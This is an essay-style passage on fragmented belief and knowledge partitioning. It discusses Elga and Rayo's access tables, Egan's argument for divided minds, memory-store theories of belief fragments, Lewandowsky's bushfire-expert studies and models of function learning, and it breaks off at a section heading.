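Elga and Rayo reply that a good table's conditions must be narrow enough to account for as many of a person's rational dispositions as possible, but broad enough for the table to describe them reasonably systematically. The table with a row for each day is not systematic enough, and a table with one row for everything accounts for too few dispositions, because it misdescribes the witness's dispositions either at the lineup or with the artist.

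In keeping with their dispositional reading, Elga and Rayo don't rely on cognitive science to divide a table into rows, and two creatures with very different brains could share a row. They leave open whether each person has a single correct table or only more and less useful ones.

This answers Egan's worry about multiplying rows, at least for a case as neat as the witness's. Her two rows cover every lineup and every sketch, including ones she hasn't seen yet, and she could easily prove them wrong by picking a beardless man. They also avoid the circularity in Norby's law, because anyone can tell that she is looking at a lineup without knowing whom she will pick.

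A row does better than a list of circumstances and choices, which Norby could still propose as a substitute, because it also predicts what the witness will do if her desires change. Suppose she decides to protect the perpetrator, and now values a misleading choice at 10 and an accurate one at −20. The same credences then predict that she will pick the beardless man at the lineup and describe a bearded man to the artist. The row gets this right, where a list on which she picks bearded men at lineups would not, because it records how she takes the world to be, which is the role we wanted beliefs to play.

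The reply is weaker when the condition is new. Suppose a detective telephones the witness and asks her to describe the man. She is neither looking at faces, as she would at a lineup, nor building up a picture with an artist. Elga and Rayo give no measure of what counts as a good balance, and their table doesn't show which row the telephone call belongs to. To work that out, we would want to know why she has one face available for recognizing and another for describing, a question they set aside. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, a chapter that compares fragments with other ways of dividing up information in the mind, warns that such divisions may be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted." Because Elga and Rayo stay neutral about mechanisms, their account is safe from refutation by psychology, but it also explains less.

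### What the confused witness believes

The gold tooth case is still a problem, because we could give that conversation its own row in the table. Lewis's "some fragment" rule would then count you as believing that the tooth is gold, since one row is enough.

Elga and Rayo's own reason for rejecting the rule comes from the "dreamt" puzzle, which Bjerring and Tang set out using a solver who fills in nothing. While she is stuck, her row must give low credence to the claim that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling, because otherwise it would predict that she writes the word down. Credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, so the same row gives high credence to the claim that "dreamt" is *not* a word with that spelling. If one row were enough for belief, she would be confident of both the claim and its negation. Yet she does nothing to suggest that she doubts the spelling of "dreamt";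 the word just hasn't occurred to her.

Elga and Rayo think the relation between tables and beliefs is too messy for any simple principle. As a rough guide, they use an idea from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who connects each belief with a cluster of dispositions that ordinary people regard as typical of it. By this guide, someone counts as believing P if her access table predicts enough of that cluster. The stuck solver has most of the dispositions of someone who knows how to spell "dreamt" and hardly any of those of someone who denies that it is spelled that way. The guide also gives a sensible result for the gold tooth. You talk as if the tooth is gold for a minute or two, but you wouldn't bet on it or tell the police to look for one.

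The witness, by contrast, has a good part of the cluster for "he had a beard" and a good part of the cluster for "he had no beard". Elga and Rayo don't say how much of a cluster is enough for belief. They put her in the same group of divided minds as Schwitzgebel's Juliet, who sincerely argues for racial equality but reacts to people as if she rejected it. We can write down exactly what the witness will do at a lineup and what she will tell the artist, and still have no good yes-or-no answer to whether she believes the man had a beard.

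## Why a mind might be divided

Elga and Rayo's tables record when the witness relies on each of her two faces, but they don't specify how her memory works, so they don't explain why she has two. In *Seeing and believing* (2008), Egan argues that a person whose perception or other ways of forming beliefs are flawed in certain ways may be better off divided, however much processing power she has. He thinks there is reason to believe that people have such flaws. He therefore rejects the natural guess that people divide their beliefs just because they can't keep everything in mind at once.

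### A driver who believes her eyes

Egan's argument concerns a perceiver whose senses sometimes mislead her and who believes what she seems to see before she can check it. Suppose Maya is driving home on a hot day and sees what looks like water across the road. It is a mirage, but she immediately believes the road is wet. Until then she believed that it hadn't rained for weeks and that this road is wet only after rain. The road was dry in every possibility she left open, so the new belief rules them all out. If she has only one system of beliefs and can't help believing what she seems to see, she has to give up one of her older beliefs.

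| What happens | Unified Maya | Divided Maya |
|---|---|---|
| The road looks wet | She believes it is wet | She believes it is wet in the fragment that guides her driving |
| This conflicts with an older belief | She stops believing that it hasn't rained | She keeps that belief in the fragment that guides her gardening |
| She draws conclusions | It rained, the forecast was wrong and the garden is soaked | The road may be slippery |
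| She acts | She slows down and decides not to water the garden | She slows down and still plans to water the garden |
| The road turns out to be dry | She must take back the belief and everything she inferred from it | She corrects the driving fragment |

The last step is harder than it looks for unified Maya because, as Egan notes in his 2021 chapter, people who discard a discredited belief often keep the conclusions they drew from it. She may therefore go on distrusting the forecast. If Maya's mind is divided, the false belief doesn't affect most of her reasoning or behavior.

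Division also has a drawback, because sometimes the road really is wet. Suppose ten of Maya's decisions depend on whether it has rained, and only her driving depends on the fragment with the new belief. If her eyes are right in 30 percent of conflicts with her older beliefs, unified Maya makes 3 good decisions out of ten on average, and divided Maya makes 0.3 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.6. The table adds a third Maya, who is unified but waits to form a belief until she has worked out whether her eyes or her older beliefs are more likely to be right.

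| How often her eyes are right in a conflict | Unified, believes at once | Divided, believes at once | Unified, checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 3 | 6.6 | 7 |
| 50 percent | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 90 percent | 9 | 1.8 | 9 |

With these invented numbers, division helps only if Maya's eyes are wrong in more than half of the conflicts. That could be true even if her eyesight is excellent, since a clash with a well-supported belief is often a sign of an illusion. But the Maya who checks first always does at least as well as the divided one. Egan's argument therefore supports division as a good second-best option for people who can't help believing before they check.

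### Do people believe before they check?

Mandelbaum (2014) argues that we generally believe what people tell us even when we know it to be false, just as we can get angry at a rock while knowing that it isn't to blame. Philosophers and psychologists call this the Spinozan theory of belief. On the rival Cartesian theory, named after Descartes, we first understand a claim and only then accept or reject it.

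The Spinozan theory gained its place in psychology through experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in the early 1990s. Bendaña and Mandelbaum report that people in these experiments accepted claims automatically, while rejecting a claim took effort and often failed. They also cite 1985 work by Wegner and colleagues, in which participants used information in their inferences despite being warned beforehand that it was false.

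Bendaña and Mandelbaum give fuller results for an experiment that Johnson and Seifert published in 1994. Participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the room where the fire started, and the sixth said they had not. After ten minutes on another task, the participants answered questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly. Of those who read the correction, 90 percent still mentioned the paint or gas. They made an average of 4.9 out of a possible ten inferences that fitted the false report. Over 90 percent could also recall the correction. A second group, which read the correction at the end of the series, gave similar results.

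This experiment is better evidence that corrections fail than that people believe before checking. The participants had no reason to doubt the fifth message when they read it, so a Cartesian would also expect them to believe it. It's also unclear whether they still believed it later. Bendaña and Mandelbaum assume that anyone who relies on a claim in a real inference, rather than a hypothetical one, believes it. But the participants had to explain the fire and had no other explanation, so some may have talked about burning paint without believing it was there, much as you might go along with talk of a man's gold tooth.

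Fazio and colleagues (2015) avoided the first of these problems by using claims that people already knew were false. Participants who read that a sari is a short pleated skirt worn by Scots later rated the claim as truer, even if they could name the kilt when asked. On a true-or-false test, they judged about half of the known falsehoods true after a single repetition. This suggests that knowledge protects people poorly against repeated claims, but a person could first reject a claim and later mistake its familiarity for a sign of truth.

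According to Steinberg, psychologists, neuroscientists and cognitive theorists have debated the Spinozan theory for decades. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* defends the theory by arguing that people who take in information while distracted later use it as a premise in their reasoning, as they would a belief. This makes the information more than a passing thought, but it doesn't show that people also believe such claims when they have time to think.

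This matters for Egan because his reason for division isn't supposed to depend on limited processing power. If people accept falsehoods mainly when they are distracted, a mind with more capacity could reject them in time and would have less need to be divided. Egan could answer that people are built to believe first and check afterward, so even an undistracted person may act before she has finished checking.

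Most of this evidence is also about sentences, while Maya's mistake is about what she sees. Quilty-Dunn, in *Believing in Perceiving*, argues that perception produces beliefs automatically and that these beliefs can persist even when people know they are seeing an illusion. Someone who has measured two lines and found them equal may still see one as longer, and on this view she may also still believe that it is longer. One objection is that she would bet that the lines are equal. A Cartesian can say that only the appearance persists, and that since measuring the lines she has believed only that they are equal.

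### What Egan's later chapter adds

In 2021, Egan extended the argument to beliefs that don't involve faulty senses. A philosophy student may become convinced that nothing causes anything, but be unable to function with that belief in mind. She might do best to argue from it in the seminar and rely on her ordinary beliefs about causes when she plays billiards.

Egan also gives a case in which division is better by the standard of evidence alone. If the evidence strongly supports a claim, a person who accepts it in one fragment and has no opinion in another responds to the evidence better than someone who rejects it in all situations. But not every division is good. Someone who thinks only of Baltimore's streets while driving in Baltimore, and only of New Brunswick's while driving in New Brunswick, saves effort and loses nothing. If the two sets of beliefs were swapped, she would get lost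 in both places. He leaves open how to rank divided minds in general, and whether a badly targeted division is a failure of rationality or of some other kind.

The chapter also makes clear that a model of a divided mind has to specify which fragments receive new evidence. If every fragment took in everything a person learned, her fragments would grow more alike, and it would be unclear how she had become divided.

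Even if division is sometimes useful, that doesn't explain why a particular person is divided. Lewis's two pictures of Princeton gave him the wrong idea of where north was and didn't protect him from any illusion. To explain cases like his, we need an account of how people store what they learn.

### Fragments as stores in memory

Bendaña and Mandelbaum think a mind is divided because memory stores beliefs in fragments, which are data structures that a person can search independently of one another. She normally updates one fragment at a time, and several fragments may hold copies of the same belief. They reject what they call the Web of Belief, on which a person keeps all her beliefs in a single store, without duplicates, and adjusts the rest whenever one changes. On their view, the more copies of a belief there are, the harder it is to dislodge. They use this to explain why people find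 it easier to accept strange news about arithmetic than evidence that they are stupid, since they think nearly everyone has copies of "I am smart" throughout their memory.

People form new fragments when they enter new environments. If you visit a café called Bar Bert for the first time and learn the word "pusillanimous" there, you store the word under the café's heading, and a reminder of Bar Bert will later help you recall it. Important information can also have its own heading. If you hear at the café about the spring migration of warblers and want to see some, you may copy the information into a fragment headed "warbler".

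When she later wonders when warblers pass through New York, she starts with the fragment her surroundings have already activated. If that fails, she looks for one headed "warbler", then for one headed by something else she has noticed, such as a tree, choosing the most recently used if there are several. As a last resort, she searches her largest fragment.

The mind automatically checks for consistency only within a fragment. If someone has a belief and its denial in the same fragment, the conflict makes her uncomfortable until she revises one of them or moves it to another fragment, where she is less likely to come across it. If the belief and its denial are in different fragments, nothing happens until something activates both. The fragments then merge, and she deletes or isolates the weaker belief.

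This gives a plausible history for Lewis's beliefs. He could have learned one direction on the street and the other on the train, and stored with each a copy of his belief that the street and the railroad were parallel. The fragments merged when he thought about both places together. But merging should have removed only the weaker of his conflicting beliefs, whereas Lewis gave up his beliefs about both compass directions.

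### The evidence from changes of place

If people store beliefs by the place where they learned them, a change of place should affect what they can remember, even when the place is irrelevant to the task. Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite research on *context-dependent memory*, which shows that people recall information better in the setting where they learned it. They also cite experiments in which people who picked up an object were more likely to forget what it was after walking into another room than after walking the same distance within one room.

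Bendaña and Mandelbaum's most detailed case comes from conditioning. A dog learns in room A that a bell means food. In room B, the experimenter rings the bell without giving food until the dog stops salivating. Back in room A, the dog salivates at the bell again, although it has learned nothing new. Psychologists call this *renewal* and have found it, in both people and animals, in almost every kind of conditioning experiment where they have looked for it. It has occurred even after as many as 160 trials without the expected outcome. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, the training in room B did not change the fragment from room A.

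Renewal is well replicated, but it doesn't require separate stores. A dog with a single store could have learned that the bell means food in room A and no food in room B. Those two lessons are consistent and together predict what the dog does.

A memory experiment by Hupbach and colleagues (2008) is harder to explain in this way. Participants memorized twenty everyday objects in a distinctive container, such as a blue basket, and later learned a second set laid out on a table. Before learning the second set, one group returned to the original room and answered a question about the first session. The other group worked in a new room with a new experimenter. When the first group tried to recall the first set, they included many objects from the second, but they didn't make the opposite mistake. The other group mixed up the sets much less, and equally in both directions.

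Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain that the reminder reopened the fragment for the first set, so the new objects went into it. A single store in which everything is equally available would not explain why mistakes ran in only one direction. Yet their explanation is incomplete, because the reminded group could recall the second set without adding objects from the first. That group must also have stored the second set somewhere else or marked its objects, so a single store with good labels might explain the results too.

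### What would count against each reading

Aronowitz illustrates the two readings with a chart of pastries that she might see in a Portuguese class. On the architectural reading, she may open a new fragment for the class even if nothing on the chart conflicts with what she already knows. On the dispositional reading, she can't open one without such a conflict. The following table applies the contrast to evidence.

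| | Dispositional reading | Architectural reading |
|---|---|---|
| When a fragment begins | When no single set of beliefs fits the person's behavior | When she opens a new store in memory |
| Effect of an irrelevant change of room | No prediction in advance | It can change which beliefs she uses |
| Evidence against it | One set of beliefs fits everything she does, or no systematic table does | Changes of setting have no effect, or active fragments conflict without merging |

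Suppose Maya learns at home, and again at work, that the library closes at six. Later, at home, she hears that it now closes at eight. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory predicts that she may still hurry from work to get there by six, because she has updated only one of her two copies of the belief. Before the change, both copies led to the same behavior, so a dispositional theorist would have counted one fragment. He can add a row to her access table once she starts hurrying, but his theory gave him no reason to expect that behavior.

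Some cases seem to count against merging. Egan suspects that the architectural theory can't explain Ron, who plays chess brilliantly while giving terrible advice in the same room. If both fragments are active, they should merge, unless his skill at chess isn't a matter of belief. Aronowitz adds an older example from Augustine's *Confessions*. Augustine had come to think that God was immaterial, but the image of God as something spread out in space kept returning, even though he knew about the conflict and fought it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum allow that fragments might sometimes synchronize without merging, which would accommodate both cases but make the theory harder to refute. They call merging speculative and suspect that the truth about memory lies between their theory and a single web.

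### Fragments and mental files

According to Michael Murez's *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, fragments may either explain little or be false as psychology. The same dilemma applies to mental files. A *mental file* is a collection of information that a thinker treats as being about one thing. Someone who doesn't realize that Havel the playwright and Havel the politician are the same man has two files for him. Aronowitz distinguishes fragments, which differ in what they represent as true, from files, which differ in how they present the thing they are about. For example, Lewis may have had one file for Nassau Street and still put it on two incompatible maps.

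Murez responds to the dilemma by keeping both notions and giving them different but complementary explanatory roles in one model of belief. Philosophers also disagree about whether files are needed. Goodman and Gray (2022) argue that we can explain without files how someone rationally treats several thoughts as being about the same thing. Clarke argues in *Mental Filing Systems* that their revision of the theory is misguided.

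The objection that fragments explain little applies most naturally to the dispositional reading, while the objection that the theory is false applies most naturally to the architectural one. Norby has already raised the second objection, pointing out that a cue can bring back one memory without others from the same memory system. Dividing fragments by topic wouldn't help, since people also contradict themselves within a single topic. Bendaña and Mandelbaum can reply that they never meant their fragments to match the large systems that psychologists distinguish. They define stores partly by what a person can access together, and they see no important difference between having two stores and having one store that the person can search only part of.

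That reply protects their theory from Norby's examples, but it brings the architectural reading much closer to the dispositional one. If any difference in access is enough to separate two fragments, a person could have a separate fragment for almost every memory. Their theory still has content because they claim that where someone learned something affects when she can use it. An experimenter can test this by controlling where people learn something and then testing them elsewhere.

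## Fire experts who predicted the same fire in two ways

Research on knowledge partitioning began with experts who had already divided their knowledge before they were studied. In *Knowledge partitioning*, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) asked expert bushfire commanders to predict which way simulated fires would spread. The commanders made opposite predictions for physically identical fires, depending on whether they thought firefighters had to control the fire or had lit it on purpose. Lewandowsky and Kirsner concluded that expertise may consist of separate bodies of knowledge, which psychologists call *parcels*, some of which are incompatible.

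### Wind against slope

Fires tend to spread with the wind and uphill. According to course notes from Charles Darwin University, flames on a hillside are closer to the fuel above them than to the fuel below, so they heat the uphill fuel before the fire reaches it, and hot air moving up the slope dries it out. *Bushfire basics*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gives a rule of thumb that a fire's speed doubles for every ten degrees of upward slope. By this rule, a fire climbs a twenty-degree slope four times as fast as it crosses flat ground.

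A fire's spread is easy to predict when the wind blows uphill. A strong downhill wind usually carries the fire down with it, though the slope slows the fire. The spread is hard to predict in a light downhill wind, because the fire may follow the wind down or climb against it.

Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths (2000), in *Competing Strategies in Categorization*, used a diagram that reduces the problem to the angle between the flames and the ground. The fire spreads toward the side where that angle is smaller. On a 20-degree slope, upright flames are 70 degrees from the ground on the uphill side and 110 degrees on the downhill side, so the fire goes uphill. A downhill wind tilts the flames downhill, which makes the angle on that side smaller.

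| Downhill tilt of the flames | Angle with the ground above | Angle with the ground below | Direction of the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 70° | 110° | uphill |
| 10° | 80° | 100° | uphill, against the wind |
| 20° | 90° | 90° | evenly balanced |
| 30° | 100° | 80° | downhill, with the wind |

When wind blows down a slope, the slope is on the sheltered side of the hill, where turbulence can make a real fire less predictable. But who lit the fire still doesn't affect the calculation.

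### The two experiments

In Lewandowsky and Kirsner's first experiment, the experts were usually accurate but made large errors when wind and slope opposed each other. They probably gave the slope too little weight. Lewandowsky, Dunn and colleagues had already noted in *Expertise in the management of bushfires* (1997) that expert firefighters sometimes underestimate the importance of terrain.

The second experiment added labels, describing some fires as fires "to be controlled" and others as back-burns. A back-burn is a fire that firefighters light in the path of an advancing fire to starve it of fuel. In a note for fire controllers in Western Australia's jarrah forests, Burrows describes back-burning as extremely effective but difficult and hazardous.

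When the wind was light and blowing downhill, the experts expected a fire to spread downhill with the wind if it was described as a fire to be controlled, but expected the same fire to spread uphill against the wind if it was described as a back-burn. They had more than 15 years' experience, and their training had strongly emphasized the physics of fire. Lewandowsky and Kirsner report that only one of the two predictions was correct. It was probably "uphill", given that the wind was light and the experts tended to neglect terrain. Novices' predictions didn't depend on the label.

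### Ignorance, guessing and carelessness

The experts seem to have known that a slope can overcome a light wind, since otherwise we would expect them to get the back-burns wrong too. The relation between wind and slope isn't too hard to learn either. In the 1997 study, Lewandowsky and colleagues found that novices could learn to use both if they saw the relation in a diagram at the start of training.

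Guessing is also a poor explanation. In *Competing Strategies*, Lewandowsky and colleagues write that the experts "uniformly" expected the fire that had to be controlled to follow the wind. If each expert had guessed once under each label, the chance of one expert saying "downhill" for the fire to be controlled and "uphill" for the back-burn would be one in four, and the chance of five experts all doing so would be 1 in 1,024. Five is only an illustration, because their summary of the study gives neither the number of experts nor any percentages. Agreement among even five experts would be enough to rule out guessing, but it would be weak evidence of how common the division is among fire commanders.

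Carelessness is harder to rule out. The experts' general accuracy suggests that they were paying attention, but an expert in a hurry might still rely on the label when wind and slope made the problem difficult. That expert could give both answers without having two complete bodies of knowledge about fire.

A defender of the unified picture could say that each expert held one consistent belief, that a light downhill wind drives ordinary fires downhill but lets back-burns climb. The dog in the renewal experiments could have learned a similar rule, that a bell means food in one room but not in another. But the two rooms differed in what followed the bell, while back-burns obey the same physics as other fires. An expert who believes that physical conditions determine where a fire goes can't consistently believe that identical conditions send two fires in opposite directions, so the defender's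 account works only if the expert can infer something about the conditions from the label "back-burn".

### What the label tells an expert

Outside the experiment, the label does carry information. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that firefighters tend not to light back-burns in strong winds. They choose starting points from which the back-burn is likely to advance toward the main fire, and often work near natural firebreaks. Back-burns are therefore more likely to follow the slope. Most fires that need controlling follow the wind overall, partly because they cover ground that slopes in various directions.

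An invented example shows how useful this can be. Suppose the wind always blows downhill, and every fire spreads uphill when the wind is light and downhill when it is strong.

| Type of fire | Light wind, fire goes uphill | Strong wind, fire goes downhill |
|---|---|---|
| 100 back-burns | 80 | 20 |
| 100 fires to be controlled | 20 | 80 |

Someone who looks only at the label and says "uphill" for back-burns and "downhill" for the rest will be right about 160 of the 200 fires. But the label helps only because it is a clue to the wind. Once she knows the wind is light, she should say "uphill" for all hundred fires in that column, including the 20 that need controlling.

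Lewandowsky and colleagues give essentially this answer to the objection that the label is informative. They accept that relying on it is reasonably accurate overall, and call the strategy "expedient". The mistake is to base the answer on the label when the wind and the slope are already known. Egan's driver, who thinks only of Baltimore's streets while in Baltimore, and the fire expert both save effort, but only the expert makes errors as a result, when a fire is unusual for its type.

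This answer works only if the experts took the description of the fire to be complete. "Back-burn" implies a larger fire nearby, and large fires can draw in the air around them. If the main fire is coming down the hill with the wind, a back-burn lit below it might be pulled uphill. An expert who assumed this would have imagined different conditions for the two fires, even though the experimenters had described the same conditions for both.

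The objection would also weaken the case against explaining the experts' error by ignorance. An expert could have given the right answer about the back-burn because she imagined air flowing toward the main fire, without ever weighing the slope against the wind. Her correct answer would then not show that she had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it for the other fire. The novices' answers don't help settle this, because they may have ignored the label either because they had no separate parcel for back-burns or because they didn't know what back-burns are usually like.

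The objection explains the errors less well. The experts also misjudged fires in the first experiment, when wind and slope were opposed, and experts were already known to underestimate the effect of terrain. Perhaps they also imagined a stronger wind than the description gave, because most fires that need controlling are driven by wind. If so, they replaced a fact about this fire with a fact about typical fires, which is the mistake Lewandowsky and colleagues describe.

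We could test the objection by showing an expert both descriptions side by side and asking her to explain her predictions. If she defended the difference by mentioning the main fire or the air flow, she would have a single consistent view and be using the label as evidence. If she saw at once that the two fires must go the same way, she would be more like Lewis when he finally thought about the street and the railroad together. We can't tell which kind of expert she is from her opposite predictions alone.

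### Why training did not remove the shortcut

The experts' reliance on a label is odd, given how much training they had in the physics of fire. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that the experts learned this shortcut early and that it then kept them from learning to weigh wind against slope. They tested this idea on novices, who learned to predict whether fires would spread uphill or downhill. The novices could do fairly well by using a simple, imperfect predictor, or perfectly by combining two others.

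In one experiment, some novices had the diagram of flames and ground throughout their training, some saw it only after an initial phase, and some never saw it. Those who had it from the start learned to combine the two predictors, while those who saw it later kept using the simple predictor they had already learned. In another experiment, an adaptive display replaced the fixed diagram, but people still used the simple predictor. With enough practice, even people who had begun with the better strategy of combining the two gradually shifted toward the simple one.

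Lewandowsky and colleagues attribute the persistence to *blocking*, in which a cue that already predicts an outcome fairly well keeps people from learning about other cues. A commander who has found that back-burns usually go uphill has little reason to work out why, so she may not realize what to do when an ordinary fire has the same wind and slope.

This explanation is plausible, but it fits a shortcut more easily than two parcels of knowledge. On the simplest shortcut account, a commander told that a fire is a back-burn predicts that it will spread uphill, whatever the wind. On the parcel account, she may still consider the wind, but she gives it less weight than she would for a fire to be controlled. An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by gradually strengthening the wind while keeping the label fixed. The experts' usual accuracy makes it unlikely that they relied only on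 labels, but they may have done so in the difficult cases where their predictions conflicted.

### Real people and a known answer

The fire experts actually gave contradictory answers, which the experimenters could compare with the known physics, whereas Lewis's story about Princeton comes from one man's memory and Elga and Rayo invented their witness. The experts also had the same task both times, which was to predict which way a fire would go. The witness has to recognize a face at the lineup but describe one to the artist, so we might attribute the conflict to a difference between two abilities. An access table for the experts would need a separate row for each label, even though the question and the physical facts stay the same.

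Norby's charge of triviality does not apply to these rows, or to the witness's, because an observer knows before an expert answers which label she has heard. The rows do not show whether she has separate stores in memory.

Bushfire CRC's *Underestimating speed and overestimating distance of a wildfire* notes that many firefighters have died or been injured because a fast-moving fire surprised and overtook them. If a commander wrongly expects a fire to go downhill, she might think a crew above it is safe. But Lewandowsky and Kirsner asked for predictions about simulated fires, and a commander at a real fire could watch the flames and correct herself.

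In *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, the philosopher Kilov argues that experts often can't respond flexibly to changes within their own field. The fire study may be a more surprising case, because the physical problem didn't change. But if the objection about unstated conditions is right, the experts were too flexible, since they filled in details that the experimenters had left out.

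Nobody seems to have repeated the study with another group of fire experts, and later experiments on knowledge partitioning have mostly used novices, so it is hard to know how far the result depends on these commanders and the way they learned their job. The study also can't show how the division began, because no experimenter had controlled the experts' years of training and experience. To find out, psychologists had to teach people a new relationship and choose which examples appeared under each label.

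## Learning one curve as two contradictory lines

*Simplified learning in complex situations* (Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang, 2002) reports four experiments in which people who weren't fire experts learned a relationship between two quantities, one of them wind. The researchers controlled which examples came with which label. People who learned a U-shaped curve later made predictions as if they had learned its two halves separately. The label determined which half they relied on, so they could make incompatible predictions for the same wind.

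### How people learn a function

A function pairs each value on one scale with a value on another, and people often have to learn one approximately. *Function Learning with an Ensemble of Linear Experts and Off-The-Shelf Category-Learning Models* (Harris and Minda, 2005) gives the examples of estimating how long you can stay in the sun before you burn and how much a used car is worth. In a typical experiment, a participant sees a value such as a wind speed, predicts another such as the speed of a fire, and then sees the right answer. After many rounds, the experimenter stops showing the right answers and adds new values, a stage called the *transfer test*.

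Psychologists usually score people by the average distance between their predictions and the right answers, because a prediction of 78 is still good, though wrong, when the answer is 79. People learn straight lines more easily than curves, and rising lines more easily than falling ones. They also predict more accurately between the values they practiced than beyond them.

Predictions outside the practiced range reveal the most about what someone has learned, because different ways of learning can give the same answers within it. *Function estimation* describes an experiment by DeLosh and colleagues in which people learned a quadratic function, whose graph is a parabola. For new values, some people continued along the parabola, as if they had worked out the function. Others gave answers close to the one they had learned for the most similar old value, as if they had only memorized examples.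 Theories of function learning divide in much the same way, according to Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) in *A rational model of function learning*. In some theories, people estimate an explicit function, while in others they learn associations and rely on similarity.

### The four experiments

Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang based their curve on the speed of a fire on a slope with the wind blowing downhill. A stronger wind slows the fire while it climbs but speeds it up once it runs downhill. A graph of fire speed against wind speed is therefore U-shaped, with its lowest point where wind and slope balance. During training, most wind speeds on the falling side of the curve were labelled "back-burn", and most on the rising side were labelled "to be controlled".

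In the first two experiments, participants learned a quadratic function, with a label signaling whether the slope was falling or rising. On the transfer test, their predictions depended on the label and were very similar to those of comparison groups who had learned only the falling half or only the rising half. When someone who had learned the whole curve saw a strong wind labeled "back-burn", she answered much like a person who had never practiced with strong winds, apparently without using what she had learned about them under the other label.

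Predictions again depended on the label when the third experiment replaced the curve with a falling straight line, but not when the fourth used a rising one. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang concluded that people simplify a difficult task by learning independent parcels of knowledge.

### A worked curve

An example with invented numbers shows how two simple parcels would produce contradictory answers. Let x be the wind and let the right answer be y = (x − 5)². Maya practices with back-burns in winds from 0 to 5 and with fires to be controlled in winds from 5 to 10. She learns the line 25 − 5x for back-burns and the line 5x − 25 for the other fires. Each line meets the curve at both ends of the range where she learned it.

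| Wind (x) | Right answer | Maya's answer for a back-burn | Maya's answer for a fire to be controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | −25 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 | −15 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | −15 | 15 |
| 10 | 25 | −25 | 25 |

When x is 8, Maya answers −15 under one label and 15 under the other, while the right answer is 9 under both. In the range where she learned each line, she is never off by more than 6.25, so her training would give her little reason to look for a better rule.

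As in this table, the real participants carried what they had learned under a label into winds where it no longer applied. The comparison groups suggest that they did so without mixing in the other half. But the example is exaggerated, because a fire can't have a negative speed. If Maya could not go below 0, she would answer 0 for a back-burn when x is 8. Someone who had memorized examples and looked for the most similar back-burn would also answer about 0, since the nearest one has x equal to 5. Raising the whole curve by 30 would distinguish them, because Maya's line would then give 15 and the nearest example would give 30.

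Maya's answers contradict each other because the label, rather than the wind, determines which line she uses. Learning the curve in two pieces doesn't by itself lead to contradiction. If she had used the falling line whenever x was below 5 and the rising line whenever it was above 5, her picture of the curve would have been V-shaped, which is inaccurate but consistent, and she would have answered 15 at x = 8 whatever the label.

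### What the redundant label shows

In the worked example, the wind alone determines the right answer, so someone who knows the wind gains nothing from the label. The label doesn't help someone who doesn't know the wind either, because the right answers run from 0 to 25 on both halves of the curve. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang also used a label that did not predict the function's values. It indicated only whether more wind would make a fire slower or faster.

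The label therefore couldn't have been a useful clue to the answer, as it might have been for the fire experts. Participants couldn't have got by with a habit of saying "slow" for back-burns and "fast" for other fires. They had to consider the wind, and they used the label to decide how to use it. The novices also had less background knowledge than the experts for filling in unstated conditions, and the experimenters had set the relationship the novices were learning.

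Because the label is redundant, two different answers for the same wind can't both be right, but a participant who gives both hasn't necessarily contradicted herself. Maya might believe that wind slows back-burns at every strength and speeds up all other fires. This belief is false but consistent, and someone who has seen back-burns only in light winds could reasonably hold it.

The training gave the real participants some evidence against that belief. The labels matched the two halves of the curve for most winds but not all, and an attentive participant could have learned from the exceptions that both kinds of fire followed the same curve. We would need to know that a participant noticed this before saying that she contradicted herself. Otherwise, her answers show only that she failed to learn something.

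### Why a rising line was different

The participants in the third experiment divided a straight falling line, so they must have learned something inaccurate under at least one label. If Maya had learned the correct line separately under each label, her two parcels would have agreed everywhere, and no transfer test could have detected the division. Such inaccuracy is plausible because people find falling lines relatively hard to learn.

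The result for the rising line has two possible explanations. Participants may have learned one line and ignored the label, or they may have learned the line twice, accurately enough for the two copies to match. These explanations differ on the architectural reading of fragments, but they are equivalent on the dispositional reading, because a single set of beliefs fits everything the participants did. The fourth experiment found no contradictory predictions, but this doesn't rule out separate stores.

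### A population of straight lines

Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke (2004) turned the idea of separate parcels into a computer model called the population of linear experts, or POLE. Each "expert" is a straight line that converts an input, such as a wind speed, into a prediction. Harris and Minda describe POLE as a large number of fixed lines controlled by a *gating network*, which learns which lines are accurate for which inputs. For each new problem, the gating network selects among the lines with some randomness.

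Harris and Minda found POLE's own mathematics hard to analyze and built two relatives of it from standard models of how people learn categories. The equations of one of them, AEGLE, show how such a model can learn two lines and let a label choose between them. Each line's prediction is

prediction = w × x − b,

where w is the line's slope and b fixes its height. The gating network compares the current problem with examples stored from training. In the version Harris and Minda simulate,

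similarity = exp(−c × distance),

where "exp" is the exponential function and c controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The distance adds up the differences between the two problems, each multiplied by the attention the model gives to that feature. For Maya's problems, it is the difference in wind times the attention to wind, plus the attention to the label if the labels differ.

Every stored example supports some lines more than others. A line's score is the sum of the examples' similarities to the current problem, each multiplied by the strength of its support for that line. If there are only two lines, one falling and one rising, the probability of using the falling line is

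exp(φ × falling score) / [exp(φ × falling score) + exp(φ × rising score)].

The number φ controls how reliably the model uses the line with the higher score.

Suppose the model has stored two examples, a back-burn with x = 2 that supports the falling line and a fire to be controlled with x = 8 that supports the rising line. It then receives a back-burn with x = 8. This new problem has the same label as the first example and the same wind as the second, so the answer depends on how much attention the model gives to each feature. This table uses invented settings, with attention to wind at 0.1, c at 1, φ at 5, and each example supporting its line with a strength of 1.

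| Attention to the label | Chance of using the falling line for a back-burn at x = 8 | Chance of using it for a fire to be controlled at x = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 6% |
| 2 | 89% | 1% |

With no attention to the label, the model behaves like a consistent learner and almost always uses the rising line for a strong wind. With a lot of attention to the label, it usually answers −15 for the back-burn and almost always answers 15 for the other fire.

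### How errors keep the lines apart

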